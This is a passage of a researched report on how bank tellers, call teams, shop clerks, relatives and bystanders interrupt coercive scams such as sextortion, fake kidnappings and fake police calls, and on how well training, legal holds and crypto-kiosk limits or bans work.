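Exposing a lie won't end a sexual blackmail victim's fear, because the criminal may really have intimate pictures. AI has made targets of people who refuse to send any. According to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, some criminals respond to a refusal by making fake ones from ordinary photos. A boy in this position already knows the picture is fake, but his classmates might not, so proving it to him doesn't help much.

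In a September 2025 notice, FinCEN (2025) asked banks to look out for what it calls financially motivated sextortion. Boys aged 14 to 17 are especially vulnerable, although many victims are adults. Minors typically pay $10 to $50 at a time, and adults $500 to $2,500. The warning signs in victims' accounts include:

- several payments in a short period, often in low, round amounts, to someone the customer has never paid before
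- payments to a country that often features in these cases and where the customer has no obvious connections
- payment notes such as "please stop" or "delete the pictures", typically late at night or early in the morning
- unusual purchases of several gift cards, which someone then redeems in a different place
- purchases of cryptocurrency through a payment app, followed by a transfer to an unfamiliar wallet

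FinCEN accepts that most of these signs are weak on their own. Teenagers often send $20 to a new friend at midnight, and the notice gives no error rates. The payment notes are much more specific, but criminals increasingly tell victims to write something innocent, such as "for orphans", which works like Harmon's renovation story. The mule's bank may have a better chance of spotting the fraud, because coaching one victim doesn't hide the many small payments that arrive from strangers and are moved out almost at once.

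Anyone who spots such a payment has to decide what to tell the victim. The threat may be real, but they can usually say truthfully that paying won't end it. FinCEN reports that blackmailers often take the first payment and demand more. It advises victims to block the blackmailer, keep the messages as evidence, and ask the police or a trusted adult for help. Take It Down, a free service, helps remove sexual images of under-18s from participating websites. When the threat is real, reducing the harm the criminal can do in these ways is more useful than trying to prove that he is lying.

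How a bank intervenes also matters more here. The victim is paying to keep a secret, so a call from the bank to the parent who shares the account might be what he fears. Fake "recovery experts" also target people who have been blackmailed, so he has reason to distrust a stranger who offers help. America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has counted at least 36 teenage suicides linked to this kind of blackmail since 2021. It would be safer for the bank to refuse the payment and immediately put him in touch with someone who can help, because a refusal alone leaves a frightened teenager to face the blackmailer's approaching deadline by himself.

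The money lost is a poor measure of this harm. The FBI received nearly 55,000 reports of sextortion and other extortion in 2024, with losses of $33.5 million, or about $600 a report. A bank that ranks its fraud controls by money saved would put controls for this problem near the bottom.

### What has been tested?

Practitioners use "breaking the spell" to mean getting a victim to step back from the caller's story. Most relevant experiments test lessons given before any scam begins. The FTC review describes a field test in which people who had learned about scammers' tactics, and about the value of waiting and checking, were much less likely to engage with a later fraudulent offer. It isn't clear whether the advice to wait contributed to this. In an older AARP study, people who had made their own plan for ending a sales call responded less to a staged pitch, but telling people to imagine the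 caller as a robber in a black ski mask did not work.

Another small experiment shows how easily people overlook a warning. Researchers gave participants a leaflet about fake technical support and an ID card holder with another warning on it. Two weeks later, they staged a call asking participants to enter a number from the back of the card. More than half did so, even though nobody had frightened them first.

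There is much less evidence on what to do once a scam is under way. The 27 people in DeLiema's gift card study indicated that direct questions from shop staff worked less well than a flat refusal to sell the cards. This fits Jackie's story. But people saved early by a clerk's question may have been less likely to end up in the study, which would make questions look less effective than they are.

The evidence is mainly practitioners' experience for passing a note, moving the customer to a private room, asking her to hang up and describing the scammer's script. The 2024 FTC review still listed as an open question whether anything counteracts the emotions that scammers stir up. A bank with hundreds of branches could at least test the written question by introducing it in half of them, chosen at random.

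## How much fraud do bank tellers and call teams stop?

A bank branch is one of the few places where a victim may meet someone trained to spot scams before she pays. Banks teach tellers to watch for customers who seem nervous, secretive or rushed, or who stay on the phone at the counter, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Bank tellers are becoming a key defense against scams* (2026). The teller's next steps vary, but one case AARP describes includes almost all of them.

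A woman in her sixties came into a Fifth Third branch in Columbus, Ohio, visibly shaken, and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. The teller offered a wire transfer or a cashier's check, but she insisted on cash. The manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office and asked about the boat, but the woman couldn't give any details. After 20 minutes, she said a county sheriff had called about a warrant for her arrest because she had missed jury duty. She said that to avoid arrest, she had to deposit the cash in a cryptocurrency machine at a local store.

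Pitts asked the woman why the police would want cash in a machine, and put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the real police. Pitts also asked her to fetch her phone from the car, where the "sheriff" had been on hold for 40 minutes. The woman wondered why a police officer would still be waiting. She kept her money, but she wasn't completely convinced it was a scam until she went to the police station and heard that there was no warrant.

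Offering a check was a good test because it would have suited most people who were really buying a boat. The rest of the intervention required a manager, a fraud team and the police, and a busy branch can't involve all of them in every large withdrawal.

A teller can spot fraud much faster when the caller's story includes something the bank can check. International Business Times UK's *81-Year-Old Outsmarts 'Chase Bank' Scammers After Being Told To Withdraw $9,000*, which retells a New York Times report, describes a widow who came to a Chase branch in Scarsdale, New York. She wanted to move $9,000 into a new account that a caller posing as Chase said the bank had opened to protect her money. The employee, Karen Battista, looked up the account number and found that it belonged to a man. The widow then mentioned for the first time that the caller was still on the line, and asked whether she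 should hang up.

The same branch failed to stop another customer, who withdrew $15,000 and said it was for home repairs. Scammers had convinced her that her daughter had been in a serious accident. Battista could disprove a claim about a Chase account in seconds, but the bank's records couldn't show whether a customer needed home repairs or her daughter was hurt. A teller could have asked for the builder's name or offered a check, though a well-coached customer might have had an answer ready.

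If questions don't work, the teller can stall. At Washington Trust, a community bank, a teller told a customer that the branch didn't give out that much cash, and quietly messaged the manager, who had known the customer for years. KFF Health News reports that the manager took the customer into an office, and the scam ended with a call to the police.

Refusing outright is harder, because customers have a legal right to their money. In Marketplace's *Someone is trying to scam you out of $50,000* (2024), a Chase spokesperson said the bank doesn't restrict customers' access to their money. Bank of America said its policy was to give customers written guidance listing warning signs.

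A refusal also achieves little if the customer can get the money from another employee. The Los Angeles Times' *Chase let an elderly customer wire more than $600,000* (2022) describes a woman whose wire transfer was refused by one Chase branch, but Chase authorised a larger one, for $231,000, the same day. Notes on the customer's account can help. Some American banks now have staff record their suspicions there so that other branches will see them, according to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*.

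### The BankSafe trial

BankSafe is AARP's free online course for bank staff on stopping the financial exploitation of older customers. AARP and Virginia Tech's 2019 evaluation of the course is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of such training. It covered 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions in 11 American states. Over six months, trained staff stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts and untrained staff stopped $54,384, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training*.

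AARP quotes this result as both "16 times" and "12 times". The first figure compares the two totals, and the second compares the averages per employee, which were $865 and $70. These averages imply about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones, so the first figure is higher partly because more people took the course. Twelve is the fairer figure, but AARP has continued to use 16.

Both figures may depend heavily on one customer. The results Next Avenue lists include a customer who avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist, but the article doesn't say whether the $900,915 includes that sum. If it does, this one case accounts for 55% of the money the trained staff saved. The table shows how much the figures would then depend on which employee happened to serve that customer.

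| | Saved per trained employee | Saved per untrained employee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $865 | $70 | 12 |
| Without the $500,000 case | $385 | $70 | 5.5 |
| If an untrained employee had stopped it | $385 | about $710 | 0.5 |

Weak evidence suggests that the total includes the single enormous case. Trained staff reported about four times as many suspected cases as untrained staff but saved 12 times as much money per head. One case that large would produce such a gap, and without it the ratio for money would be much closer to the ratio for cases. However, trained staff might also have been better at stopping large frauds.

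The trained and untrained staff may also have differed before the course began. AARP recruited the banks and credit unions, which got early access to the course in return for taking part in the study. It calls the untrained staff a control group, but its accounts of the study don't say whether they were chosen at random. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* describes them as employees who "didn't complete the training", so some of them may have started it and given up. If the keener employees were the ones who finished the course, they might have stopped more fraud than their colleagues even without it.

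The course probably taught people something. Scores on a knowledge test rose by 133% for trained employees, compared with 33% for the others. But the course also taught employees to report what they saw, so trained tellers may have recorded successes that untrained tellers would not have.

Random assignment would deal with the first of these problems, and it isn't especially difficult. *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse* (Harries, Davies and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned 154 trainee health and social care workers to receive training or not. It measured how the trainees judged written cases, not whether anyone kept their money. A bank could use the same design and measure how much money its customers keep.

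A bigger limitation is that the BankSafe trial provides little evidence about how often a trained teller could stop coercive fraud by a stranger on the phone. In 70% of the cases where BankSafe staff saved money, the suspected perpetrator was a member of the customer's family, and most of the course deals with perpetrators the victim knows. An aunt whose nephew brings her to the counter may be relieved when someone steps in, but Helen, who thinks her daughter's life depends on the payment, will resist.

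BankSafe could still be well worth doing. The original course took an hour, so it would be cheap even if the true gain were $315 per employee over six months, the difference left after removing the $500,000 case. AARP's larger claims are harder to rely on. It estimates that trained organisations have saved $400 million since 2019, and a later article gives a figure above $450 million. AARP based the $400 million estimate partly on the average savings in the 2019 study, so any error in that average carries over to the total.

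### Britain's Banking Protocol

Under Britain's Banking Protocol, which began in 2016, branch staff who suspect a scam take the customer aside and ask more questions. If the answers confirm the suspicion, they call the local police, who send a priority response to the branch. Action Fraud's *£100 million of fraud stopped through bank branch rapid response scheme* says that customers may also get fraud advice, a referral to social services and extra checks on later payments.

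The police can do things a teller can't. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to their branch for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. Staff called the police, who arrested both roofers. When the criminal is on the phone, the police have nobody to arrest at the branch, but a real officer can still tell the customer that the "detective" who rang her is a fake.

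The figures below come from Action Fraud's *Bank branch response scheme prevents victims losing £38m to fraud in 2018*, Credit Connect's *Banking Protocol scheme stops £202m of fraud* (2022), Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* and UK Finance. The averages for 2021 and 2025 are calculated from the totals.

| Year | Prevented losses | Calls to police | Average per call | Arrests |
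|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £38m | 4,240 | £8,960 | 231 |
| 2021 | £60.7m | 10,072 | £6,027 | 162 |
| 2023 | £54.7m | – | – | – |
| 2025 | £58.8m | 12,034 | £4,886 | 136 |

The running totals imply that the scheme prevented about £117 million in 2022 and 2024 together, so the annual figure has stayed close to £60 million since 2021. The number of calls has kept rising, and the average amount protected per call is now little more than half what it was in 2018. Arrests have fallen from about five per 100 calls to one. The published totals are consistent with staff calling the police on weaker suspicions, or with more criminals working remotely instead of sending someone to collect the cash.

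The scheme prevented £58.8 million of fraud in 2025, while victims lost £35.8 million in APP scams through branches. These figures don't show that tellers stop 62% of the money, because the scheme also covers cash withdrawals, which the £35.8 million leaves out. There were 36% fewer branch scam payments in 2025 than in 2021, while calls to the police rose by 19%. This could mean that tellers are catching a larger share of scams, or just that they are calling more often.

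Nobody has published a comparison group for the Protocol. Some of these customers would have changed their minds anyway, and others may have gone home and paid from an app. The scheme had rolled out nationally by March 2018, which makes a new comparison difficult. But police forces joined at different times before then, so researchers with the original data could check whether losses fell first in the areas that joined first.

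Evidence on false alarms is also lacking. Brown (2020), in *Banking Protocol stops £19m of fraud in first half of 2020*, reports 3,250 calls to the police in six months but only 1,149 "potential victims". About two in three calls may not have involved a scam, or the two numbers may count different things. Banks could settle this by publishing how often the police concluded that the customer's payment was genuine.

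### Bank teams that phone customers

Most people now pay from a phone or computer, so a bank employee who wants to talk to them usually has to ring them. Chase has a Scam Interruption Team for this. According to Chase's *JPMC announces largest financial fraud and scam prevention effort in firm's history*, behavioural psychologists and investigators helped develop the team, and its staff contact customers to stop scams in real time.

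JPMorgan Chase also hired a behavioural scientist, Elizabeth Huppert, who has studied customers' calls with scammers. She found that scammers' targets have often learned to distrust their own bank, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Tellers Play Detective in Face of Rising Fraud*. She tries to lower their trust in the scammer and raise their trust in the bank, "enough that they have some doubt". This is a sensible aim, because a customer can agree to wait an hour without accepting that the whole story is false. Pitts's customer, for example, still had some doubts after deciding not to pay.

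Unlike a teller, a call team has to convince the customer that it really works for the bank. A "safe account" scam starts with a call from someone pretending to be the bank's fraud department, so a customer may hear from "Chase" twice in one morning and have no way to tell which caller is genuine. The scammer may also have warned her that a dishonest employee will call. The bank can ask her to hang up and dial the number on her card, but if the scammer is still on the other line, she may not answer the bank's call. A call is therefore more likely to work if the bank holds the payment until she calls back.

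The Scarsdale widow's caller had also suggested that branch staff might be involved in the fraud. She went to the branch anyway, because she knew and trusted the people there. A call centre can't easily offer that familiarity.

Chase's public evidence is mainly cases like hers and the one at the same branch that went wrong. Jeff Kreisler, head of behavioural science at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, says in RMA's *Could Behavioral Science Improve Fraud-Fighting Results at Your Bank?* that the metrics for his work are less clear than other banking metrics. That is understandable for work such as changing workplace culture, but a call team should be easier to evaluate. On days when the team has more suspicious payments than it can handle, the bank could randomly choose which customers to call among those with similar risk scores, then compare the losses of customers it called with those of customers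 it didn't.

Britain has tried to extend the Banking Protocol to phone and online payments. Call-centre staff first ask the customer to visit a branch, and if she can't, they can send the police to her home. By April 2022, 42 of the 45 police forces had signed up. In one case, telephone-banking staff alerted the police and saved a customer from losing £165,000 to a romance scam. But Which?, a consumer organisation, later reported that the extension seemed to have stalled. Asking someone like Helen to come to a branch lets staff see her in person, but it also gives the caller time to send her to a shop instead.

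### When can American staff report or hold a payment?

An American bank that suspects a customer is being exploited may worry about being sued for sharing the customer's private information. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the Senior Safe Act, a 2018 federal law, protects banks, credit unions, brokerages, investment advisers and insurers from such suits if they have trained their staff to recognise exploitation and report it in good faith to the proper authorities. The training requirement gives them a legal reason to use courses like BankSafe. The Act doesn't give anyone the power to hold the money, though.

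FINRA Rule 2165 lets US brokerages temporarily hold a withdrawal if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokerages, allows the first hold to last up to 15 business days. The rule doesn't require brokerages to place holds, and it doesn't cover ordinary bank accounts. A bank's power to delay payments from those accounts depends on its contract with the customer and on state law, whereas the UK and Singapore have national laws on delaying payments.

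A 15-day hold would outlast almost any fake kidnapping, because the caller wants the money the same day. But these powers exist mostly to protect older or impaired people from exploitation. Rule 2165 would not cover a healthy 40-year-old who thought her child had been kidnapped, even if the scam looked obvious to her broker.

States have adopted their laws at different times, so researchers can compare losses in states that already have one with losses in states that don't. Counting reports would be a poor substitute, because staff with legal protection should report more even if the amount of fraud stays the same. *Preventing fraud victimisation against older adults* (Button, Karagiannopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes research on preventing fraud against older adults as limited.

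### Do tellers intrude on customers or profile them by age?

Many people would dislike explaining to a stranger why they want their own money. Older customers may get these questions most often. The customers the Banking Protocol helped in 2018 were 71 on average, though this could be because older people use branches more, because criminals target them, or because staff are quicker to suspect they are confused.

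In one AARP survey, 92% of adults over 50 wanted bank staff to be trained to recognise and stop financial exploitation. This is strong support for the general idea, but people may feel differently when a teller asks how they plan to spend their own money. Even a successful intervention can be humiliating. The Washington Trust customer was so embarrassed that she didn't tell her family what had happened. Taking customers to a private room makes it easier to talk and spares them from explaining themselves in front of the queue.

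Selecting customers by age also misses victims. Jackie, the student whom a fake tax official sent to buy gift cards, was 19, and people in their thirties were the largest group of victims in Japan's fake police scams. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to ask the same questions of anyone who wants an unusually large sum in cash or is paying a new account while on the phone. Scammers will learn the standard questions, so staff also need to be free to ask different ones.

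Relatives were the suspected perpetrators in 70% of BankSafe's successful cases, so calling a relative named on the account could alert the thief. In a fake kidnapping, however, that call may be the quickest way to end the scam. The teller should therefore try to find out what the customer believes is happening before deciding whom to call. If the customer won't say, calling the police is safer than calling a relative who might be taking the money.

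Staff probably face such decisions fairly often. In a survey of 898 employees at five Irish banks, two-thirds had at some point suspected that someone was financially abusing a customer (Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy, 2019, *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse*).

### What a cloned voice changes at the counter

Tellers don't hear the call, so a cloned voice wouldn't have changed the information Pitts or Battista had. But cloning weakens one check a teller might try, which is asking to speak to Anna on Helen's phone. The man who claims to be holding Anna can play a few words in her voice. The teller has never met Anna, and Helen will tell him the voice is Anna's.

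Calling Anna's own number from the branch's phone avoids this problem, because a scammer who fakes the name on an incoming call doesn't normally receive calls to the real number.

The teller would also do better to ask Helen "Has anyone told you not to ring your daughter?" than "Are you sure you heard her?" The first question directs Helen's attention to the caller's instructions, which are suspicious however good the voice was. She will probably answer yes to the second, and may then feel she has to defend that answer.

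None of this helps if Helen says the money is for a new kitchen, because the teller won't know there was a call. He could tell every customer who withdraws a large sum that scammers can now copy a relative's voice, and offer to ring the relative for them. Helen could then accept without having to admit she had lied about the kitchen.

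## What do shop clerks, relatives and strangers stop?

Many of the people who could stop a payment don't work in a bank. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026) covers fraud from January to June 2026. It counts the frauds that someone stopped before the victim paid and sorts them by who stepped in. The averages and some of the groupings below are derived from its figures.

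| Who stepped in | Stopped, first half of 2025 | Stopped, first half of 2026 | Money protected, 2026 | Average, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff | 375 | 353 | ¥1,139.9m | ¥3,229,000 |
| Convenience-store clerks | 365 | 343 | ¥33.4m | ¥97,000 |
| Members of the public, outside their work | 113 | 104 | ¥82.2m | ¥790,000 |
| Other people at work, such as care workers | 66 | 47 | ¥27.3m | ¥581,000 |
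| Police and call centres | 126 | 51 | ¥3.9m | ¥77,000 |
| Total | 1,045 | 898 | ¥1,286.8m | ¥1,433,000 |

Japanese convenience stores sell electronic money, a prepaid code that works much like a gift card, and many also have a cash machine. Their clerks stopped almost as many frauds as bank staff did, but bank staff protected 34 times as much money. The average sum a clerk protected was about $600.

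The members of the public include friends, acquaintances and other people using a cash machine. The police don't say whether they also include relatives. Friends, relatives and strangers probably stop far more frauds than the police record, because a son who tells his mother to hang up has little reason to report it.

### Why they stop many frauds but save little money

Over the same six months, criminals in Tokyo completed 3,100 frauds and took ¥34.5 billion. If every fraud that someone stopped would otherwise have succeeded, people who intervened stopped 22% of cases but saved less than 4% of the money. Both shares could be too high, because some victims might have backed out by themselves. The share of money saved could also be too low, because a victim whom a clerk stops from buying one ¥50,000 card might have gone on to buy ten more.

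Part of the gap comes from a few very large losses. The average completed fraud cost ¥11.1 million, nearly eight times the average sum that interveners protected. The 146 cases of ¥50 million or more made up 47% of losses, while the 63% of cases below ¥5 million made up 9%. But even without those 146 cases, interveners saved less than 7% of the money.

Tokyo's victims sent 48% of the money they lost through online banking and 23% in cryptocurrency, so 71% left by routes where the victim usually doesn't have to meet anyone. Another 13% was transferred at a cash machine or bank counter, and 13% was handed to the criminals as cash or gold. The remaining 3% includes bank cards and electronic money, so even if clerks had stopped every purchase of electronic money by a fraud victim, they could have prevented at most 3% of the losses.

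Victims still lost ¥10.2 billion through cash machines, counters, handovers and a small "other" category. If all the money that interveners protected would have gone through these same routes, they saved about 11% of the money at risk there. So some victims must be getting large sums past people who could have stopped them, perhaps by telling a story about home repairs or withdrawing a little at a time.

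Interveners stopped 14% fewer frauds than the year before, while the police recorded 16% more. Half of the fall was among police and call centres, and bank staff and clerks each stopped only 6% fewer. Meanwhile, investment and romance scams that began on social media nearly doubled, from 532 cases to 1,046, and all other fraud fell by 3%. Clerks therefore seem to be stopping about the same share of the frauds they are likely to encounter as before, but those frauds make up a shrinking share of the total.

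### Gift cards and electronic money

A criminal who asks for gift cards needs only the numbers on the back. Once the victim reads them out, someone else can spend the money within minutes, so the sale is often the last chance to stop the fraud in person.

Shimane Prefectural Police's *未然防止通信* (2025), a newsletter that thanks local shops and banks, gives examples of staff stopping fraud. In one, a clerk spoke to a customer about to buy electronic money to pay a fake bill. In another, someone questioned a customer about to make a transfer at a cash machine. Staff in the prefecture stopped about ¥29 million of fraud in the first three months of 2025.

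In Japan, a police officer is assigned to each convenience store that joins a national scheme, and regularly advises its staff on preventing crime. The Cabinet Secretariat's *「国民を詐欺から守るための総合対策 2.0」の取組状況* (2026), a progress report on the government's fraud plan, says police forces in all 47 prefectures had adopted the scheme by the end of May 2026. Clerks can also be victims. Some criminals phone a shop, pose as the company that issues the electronic money, and trick the clerk into giving them the right to spend it. The government arranged for shops to be warned about this in August 2025, so training has to cover scam calls to clerks as well as to customers.

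In 2018, Walmart, Target and Best Buy agreed with the attorneys general of New York and Pennsylvania to reduce their gift card limits, train staff and restrict the purchase of gift cards with other gift cards. Maryland's Gift Card Scams Prevention Act of 2024 requires shops to train employees who regularly sell the cards. It also requires secure packaging, which mainly guards against thieves who copy numbers from cards on the rack. The packaging can't protect a customer who reads the numbers on her card to a caller.

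A notice beside the cards is cheap and might help someone who already has doubts, like Moses Harmon, who passed his bank teller a note. It will do much less for someone who thinks the police are about to arrest her. Training has a different problem, because victims like Jackie have answers ready for the usual questions.

Purchase limits don't depend on the customer's honesty, so they should work better when a scammer has coached the victim to lie. But if another shop is nearby, a limit only slows her down. With a $500 limit, she would need four purchases to meet a $2,000 demand. Four clerks would have a chance to notice something, but none would know about the other three purchases.

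Nobody seems to have tested properly whether notices, training or limits reduce what victims lose. A large supermarket chain could do so by introducing a new rule in half its shops, chosen at random, and asking the card issuers how many cards from each shop victims later reported. Issuers can usually tell which shop sold a card, so this would capture the frauds clerks missed as well as those they stopped. The chain would also need to check whether more victims had started buying cards from its competitors.

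### Cryptocurrency kiosks

A cryptocurrency kiosk looks like a cash machine and often stands in a petrol station or corner shop. The customer puts in cash, and the machine sends cryptocurrency to a digital wallet. In a scam, the caller supplies the wallet's address, so the money goes straight to the criminal. The shop usually has no part in the sale, so its clerk may never speak to the victim.

Wisconsin Public Radio reports that nearly 11,000 Americans complained about kiosk scams in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023, with losses of $246.7 million, or roughly $22,000 per complaint. The FBI received more than 13,460 complaints in 2025, according to AARP, and in the 2024 cases where it knew the victim's age, people aged 60 and over accounted for 86% of losses. Extortion and impersonating officials are among the frauds the FBI associates most closely with kiosks, so kiosks matter more for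 coercive fraud than you would guess from their share of total losses.

American states have responded with a mix of limits, warnings, refunds and bans. The table lists some of the main examples, with Australia for comparison.

| Place | Date | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | In force 2025 | A$5,000 limit on cash deposits and withdrawals, customer checks, scam warnings |
| Arizona | In force September 2025 | $2,000 a day for new customers and $10,500 for others, refunds for some new customers |
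| Colorado | In force January 2026 | $2,000 a day, refunds for some first payments |
| Indiana | Signed March 2026 | Ban |
| Wisconsin | In force April 2026 | $1,000 a day, refunds, printed and on-screen warnings |
| Hawaii | 2026 | Ban on deposits |
| Minnesota | In force August 2026 | Ban, with all machines removed by 31 December |

Michael Gavigan, a lawyer at Wisconsin's financial regulator, argued that without a daily limit the harm could be "essentially unlimited". He said a victim who has to return day after day has more chances to realise what is happening. His argument makes sense for scams that last for weeks. At Wisconsin's limit, someone would need 22 days to lose $22,000, and the woman in Columbus who tried to withdraw $15,000 to avoid a fake arrest would have needed 15 days.

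A fake kidnapping is usually over in a day, so the limit mainly caps the loss. A caller who wants $8,000 from a parent can get only $1,000 through a Wisconsin kiosk. But if each company enforces the limit separately, he may be able to send the parent to another company's machine. He can also switch to wire transfers or gift cards.

Arizona's rules suit coercive fraud better than slow scams. The Arizona Attorney General's *Cryptocurrency ATM Fraud* gives a daily limit of $2,000 for new customers, meaning those who have had a wallet for less than ten days, and $10,500 after that. A patient investment scammer can wait for the higher limit, but a fake kidnapper can't. New customers who report the fraud within 30 days can also claim a full refund, including fees, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). That is enough time for the victim of a fake kidnapping but too little for many investment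 victims.

Colorado's refund is narrower. The customer must prove fraud, the payment must be their first, and it must have involved an exchange outside the country, according to Axios (2025). A victim whom a caller forces to make three payments in an afternoon could therefore recover at most one. A refund duty also gives the operator a reason to stop suspicious payments, but that reason is weaker if few victims qualify.

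Most of these laws also require warnings. Axios' *States crack down on bitcoin ATMs as scams surge* (2025) describes a Rhode Island law that requires kiosks to state clearly that cryptocurrency payments are irreversible. Wisconsin requires a printed warning in at least 20-point type, which the customer must acknowledge before paying, according to PYMNTS. But a frightened customer may pay even if she already knows she can't get the money back.

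#### Have the kiosk rules worked?

Wisconsin has the most direct early evidence. *Crypto ATM scams have wreaked havoc in Wisconsin* (Szczap, 2026) reports that police and regulators think the state's crypto ATM restrictions are already helping. *How much is Wisconsin's crypto ATM law limiting scams?*, PBS Wisconsin's October 2026 republication of the story, says the rules have reduced scam complaints about kiosks.

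This is encouraging, but the law was less than six months old, and a fall in kiosk complaints could just mean that criminals now send people elsewhere. A more informative test would compare older Wisconsin residents' total fraud losses, across all payment methods, with losses in similar states that had no limits. Texas could be one of those states. Criminals used kiosks to take $56 million from Texans in 2025, and lawmakers there were still calling for regulation in July 2026 (Runnels, 2026, *Crypto kiosks were used to scam $56 million from Texans last year*).

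The national increase from 2024 to 2025 is weak evidence of whether limits work, because many of the laws took effect late in 2025 or in 2026. Much of the Australian evidence also concerns the scale of the problem. AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, obtained data from nine operators and found that people over 50 accounted for almost 72% of the value of kiosk transactions. In a separate police operation, investigators looked at 90 users and, according to AUSTRAC, found victims, mules and offenders among them. One woman had lost more than A$200,000. AUSTRAC announced its A$5,000 limit in *Crypto ATM providers to meet minimum standards* and promised to keep the effects under review.

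#### Limits or a ban?

Indiana's ban began as a bill to regulate kiosks. Operators told legislators that the rules would drive them out of the state, and law enforcement officials described the machines' role in defrauding older people. The legislature then rewrote the bill as a ban. Property owners who knowingly allow a kiosk on their premises can also be liable, which gives shop owners a reason to care about machines they don't run.

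Minnesota's ban on crypto ATMs took effect on 1 August 2026, after residents had reported losing nearly $1 million (Cirrone, 2026, *Minnesota's ban on crypto ATMs goes into effect*). Hawaii chose to ban deposits at the kiosks. The FBI put kiosk losses there at $3.85 million in 2025 (Maui Now, 2026, *New law protects consumers from cryptocurrency kiosk/ATM fraud*).

New Zealand's cabinet agreed in principle to ban crypto ATMs in June 2025, but dropped the idea a year later in favour of powers to restrict cash payments for cryptocurrency. The government argues in *Crypto ATMs to get guardrails, not the guillotine* (2026) that the machines have legitimate uses, including for people who rely on cash and want to invest.

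The disagreement depends largely on how many customers aren't being scammed or breaking the law. The Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions cites an investigation by Iowa's attorney general that found the overwhelming majority of kiosk transactions in Iowa were scam-related. If that is true generally, a ban would inconvenience few honest people. But the department also says the rate of illicit transactions at kiosks is twice that of the cryptocurrency industry as a whole, which could still be a small share. Both claims could be true if investigators miss most scam payments by looking only for wallets already linked to crime. More states could settle this by contacting a random sample of customers, not just suspicious ones.

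A ban on the machines should work equally well whether or not the caller uses a cloned voice, because no caller can persuade a victim to use a machine that has been removed. Its weakness is that callers may direct victims to other payment methods. Researchers could test for this by checking whether losses through gift cards, wire transfers and couriers rose faster in Indiana than in neighbouring states after the machines disappeared.

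### Relatives and trusted contacts

Relatives know things that a clerk doesn't, such as whether the victim is really paying for a new kitchen. But they can help only if they find out about the payment in time.

A customer can choose a trusted contact beforehand, whom the firm may call if something looks wrong. FINRA's Rule 4512 requires American brokerages to make reasonable efforts to obtain one for each individual customer's account. The contact doesn't gain any power to trade or withdraw money, and the customer can decline to name anyone.

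This could work very well against a fake kidnapping. Helen would quite likely choose Anna, the supposed hostage, so a bank checking the payment would call Anna, who could say she was at work. Helen wouldn't have to admit that a kidnapper was on the phone. But the bank would have to hold the payment while it called, and someone would have to answer.

Trusted contacts are a weaker defence against scammers who pose as police. A son can't prove that his mother isn't under investigation, though he can ring the real police or ask why an officer would want her savings. A bank that calls a relative also risks revealing a blackmail victim's secret or alerting a thief in the family. It should therefore ask the contact open questions first and say as little as possible about the account.

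Shared alerts are simpler. A bank could text Helen's husband whenever she sends more than £1,000 to someone new. The text may arrive too late to stop an instant payment, but he could still contact the bank in time for it to freeze the money before the mule moves it on. Alerts should be more useful when the criminal takes the money in stages. Many of Tokyo's 146 largest cases probably involved several payments, and a relative who learned of the first might have saved most of the money. The threshold needs to be high enough to exclude ordinary shopping, because relatives would soon ignore frequent alerts.

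The main objection to alerting relatives is privacy. Many adults don't want their children to see what they buy, and an abusive partner could use the alerts to control someone. An alert that covers only large payments to new payees reveals much less than full access to the account, and the customer should be able to turn alerts off. A scammer could tell the customer to do so, so the bank could delay the change by a day or two.

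Voice cloning also affects relatives more directly than clerks or tellers. If Helen puts the call on speaker, her husband may think he recognises Anna's voice and become a second victim. Del Mastro's husband obeyed the caller too. But a second person usually has a second phone, so Helen's husband can ring Anna while Helen keeps the caller talking, without having to judge whether the voice is real.

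### When can a bystander notice a fraud on a phone?

Strangers can most easily spot a phone fraud when the caller talks the victim through a transfer at a cash machine. The next person in the queue can see that the victim is taking instructions, even if he can't hear them. Refund fraud in Japan often works this way. A caller posing as an official says the victim is owed money, then has her send money instead. Tokyo recorded 387 refund frauds in the first half of 2026, 80% more than a year earlier.

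Some Japanese financial institutions have installed cash machines that detect when a customer is using a phone, and the Cabinet Secretariat reports that police are urging others to do the same. But phone use is only grounds for suspicion, since plenty of people talk to a friend while withdrawing cash. A criminal can also try to evade detection by telling the victim to put her phone in her bag and leave the call running.

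Scams by fake police often avoid public places altogether. Nagano Prefectural Police's *令和７年７月末の電話でお金詐欺(特殊詐欺)等発生傾向* (2025) describes callers who tell the victim that the investigation is confidential, so she mustn't discuss it with anyone. Some order her to stay in a hotel and report in every two hours. The callers show her a fake police badge and what looks like an arrest warrant on video, then tell her to transfer her money so they can examine it. The prefecture recorded 58 such cases in the first seven months of 2025, with average losses of ¥8.3 million.

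At the hotel, she is away from the relatives most likely to notice that she is frightened. The receptionist sees only a quiet guest who seldom leaves her room. A relative who can't find her could ring between her two-hourly reports and ask whether someone claiming to be a police officer has told her to keep a secret. This could help only if he already knew about the scam and she answered.

Bystanders may also watch the wrong people. People in their twenties and thirties were the victims in nearly 40% of fake police cases in Japan over seven months of 2025, according to The Japan Times (2025), and the callers often have victims send everything they own by online transfer. A clerk who looks out for confused pensioners at a cash machine won't see younger victims who pay from home.

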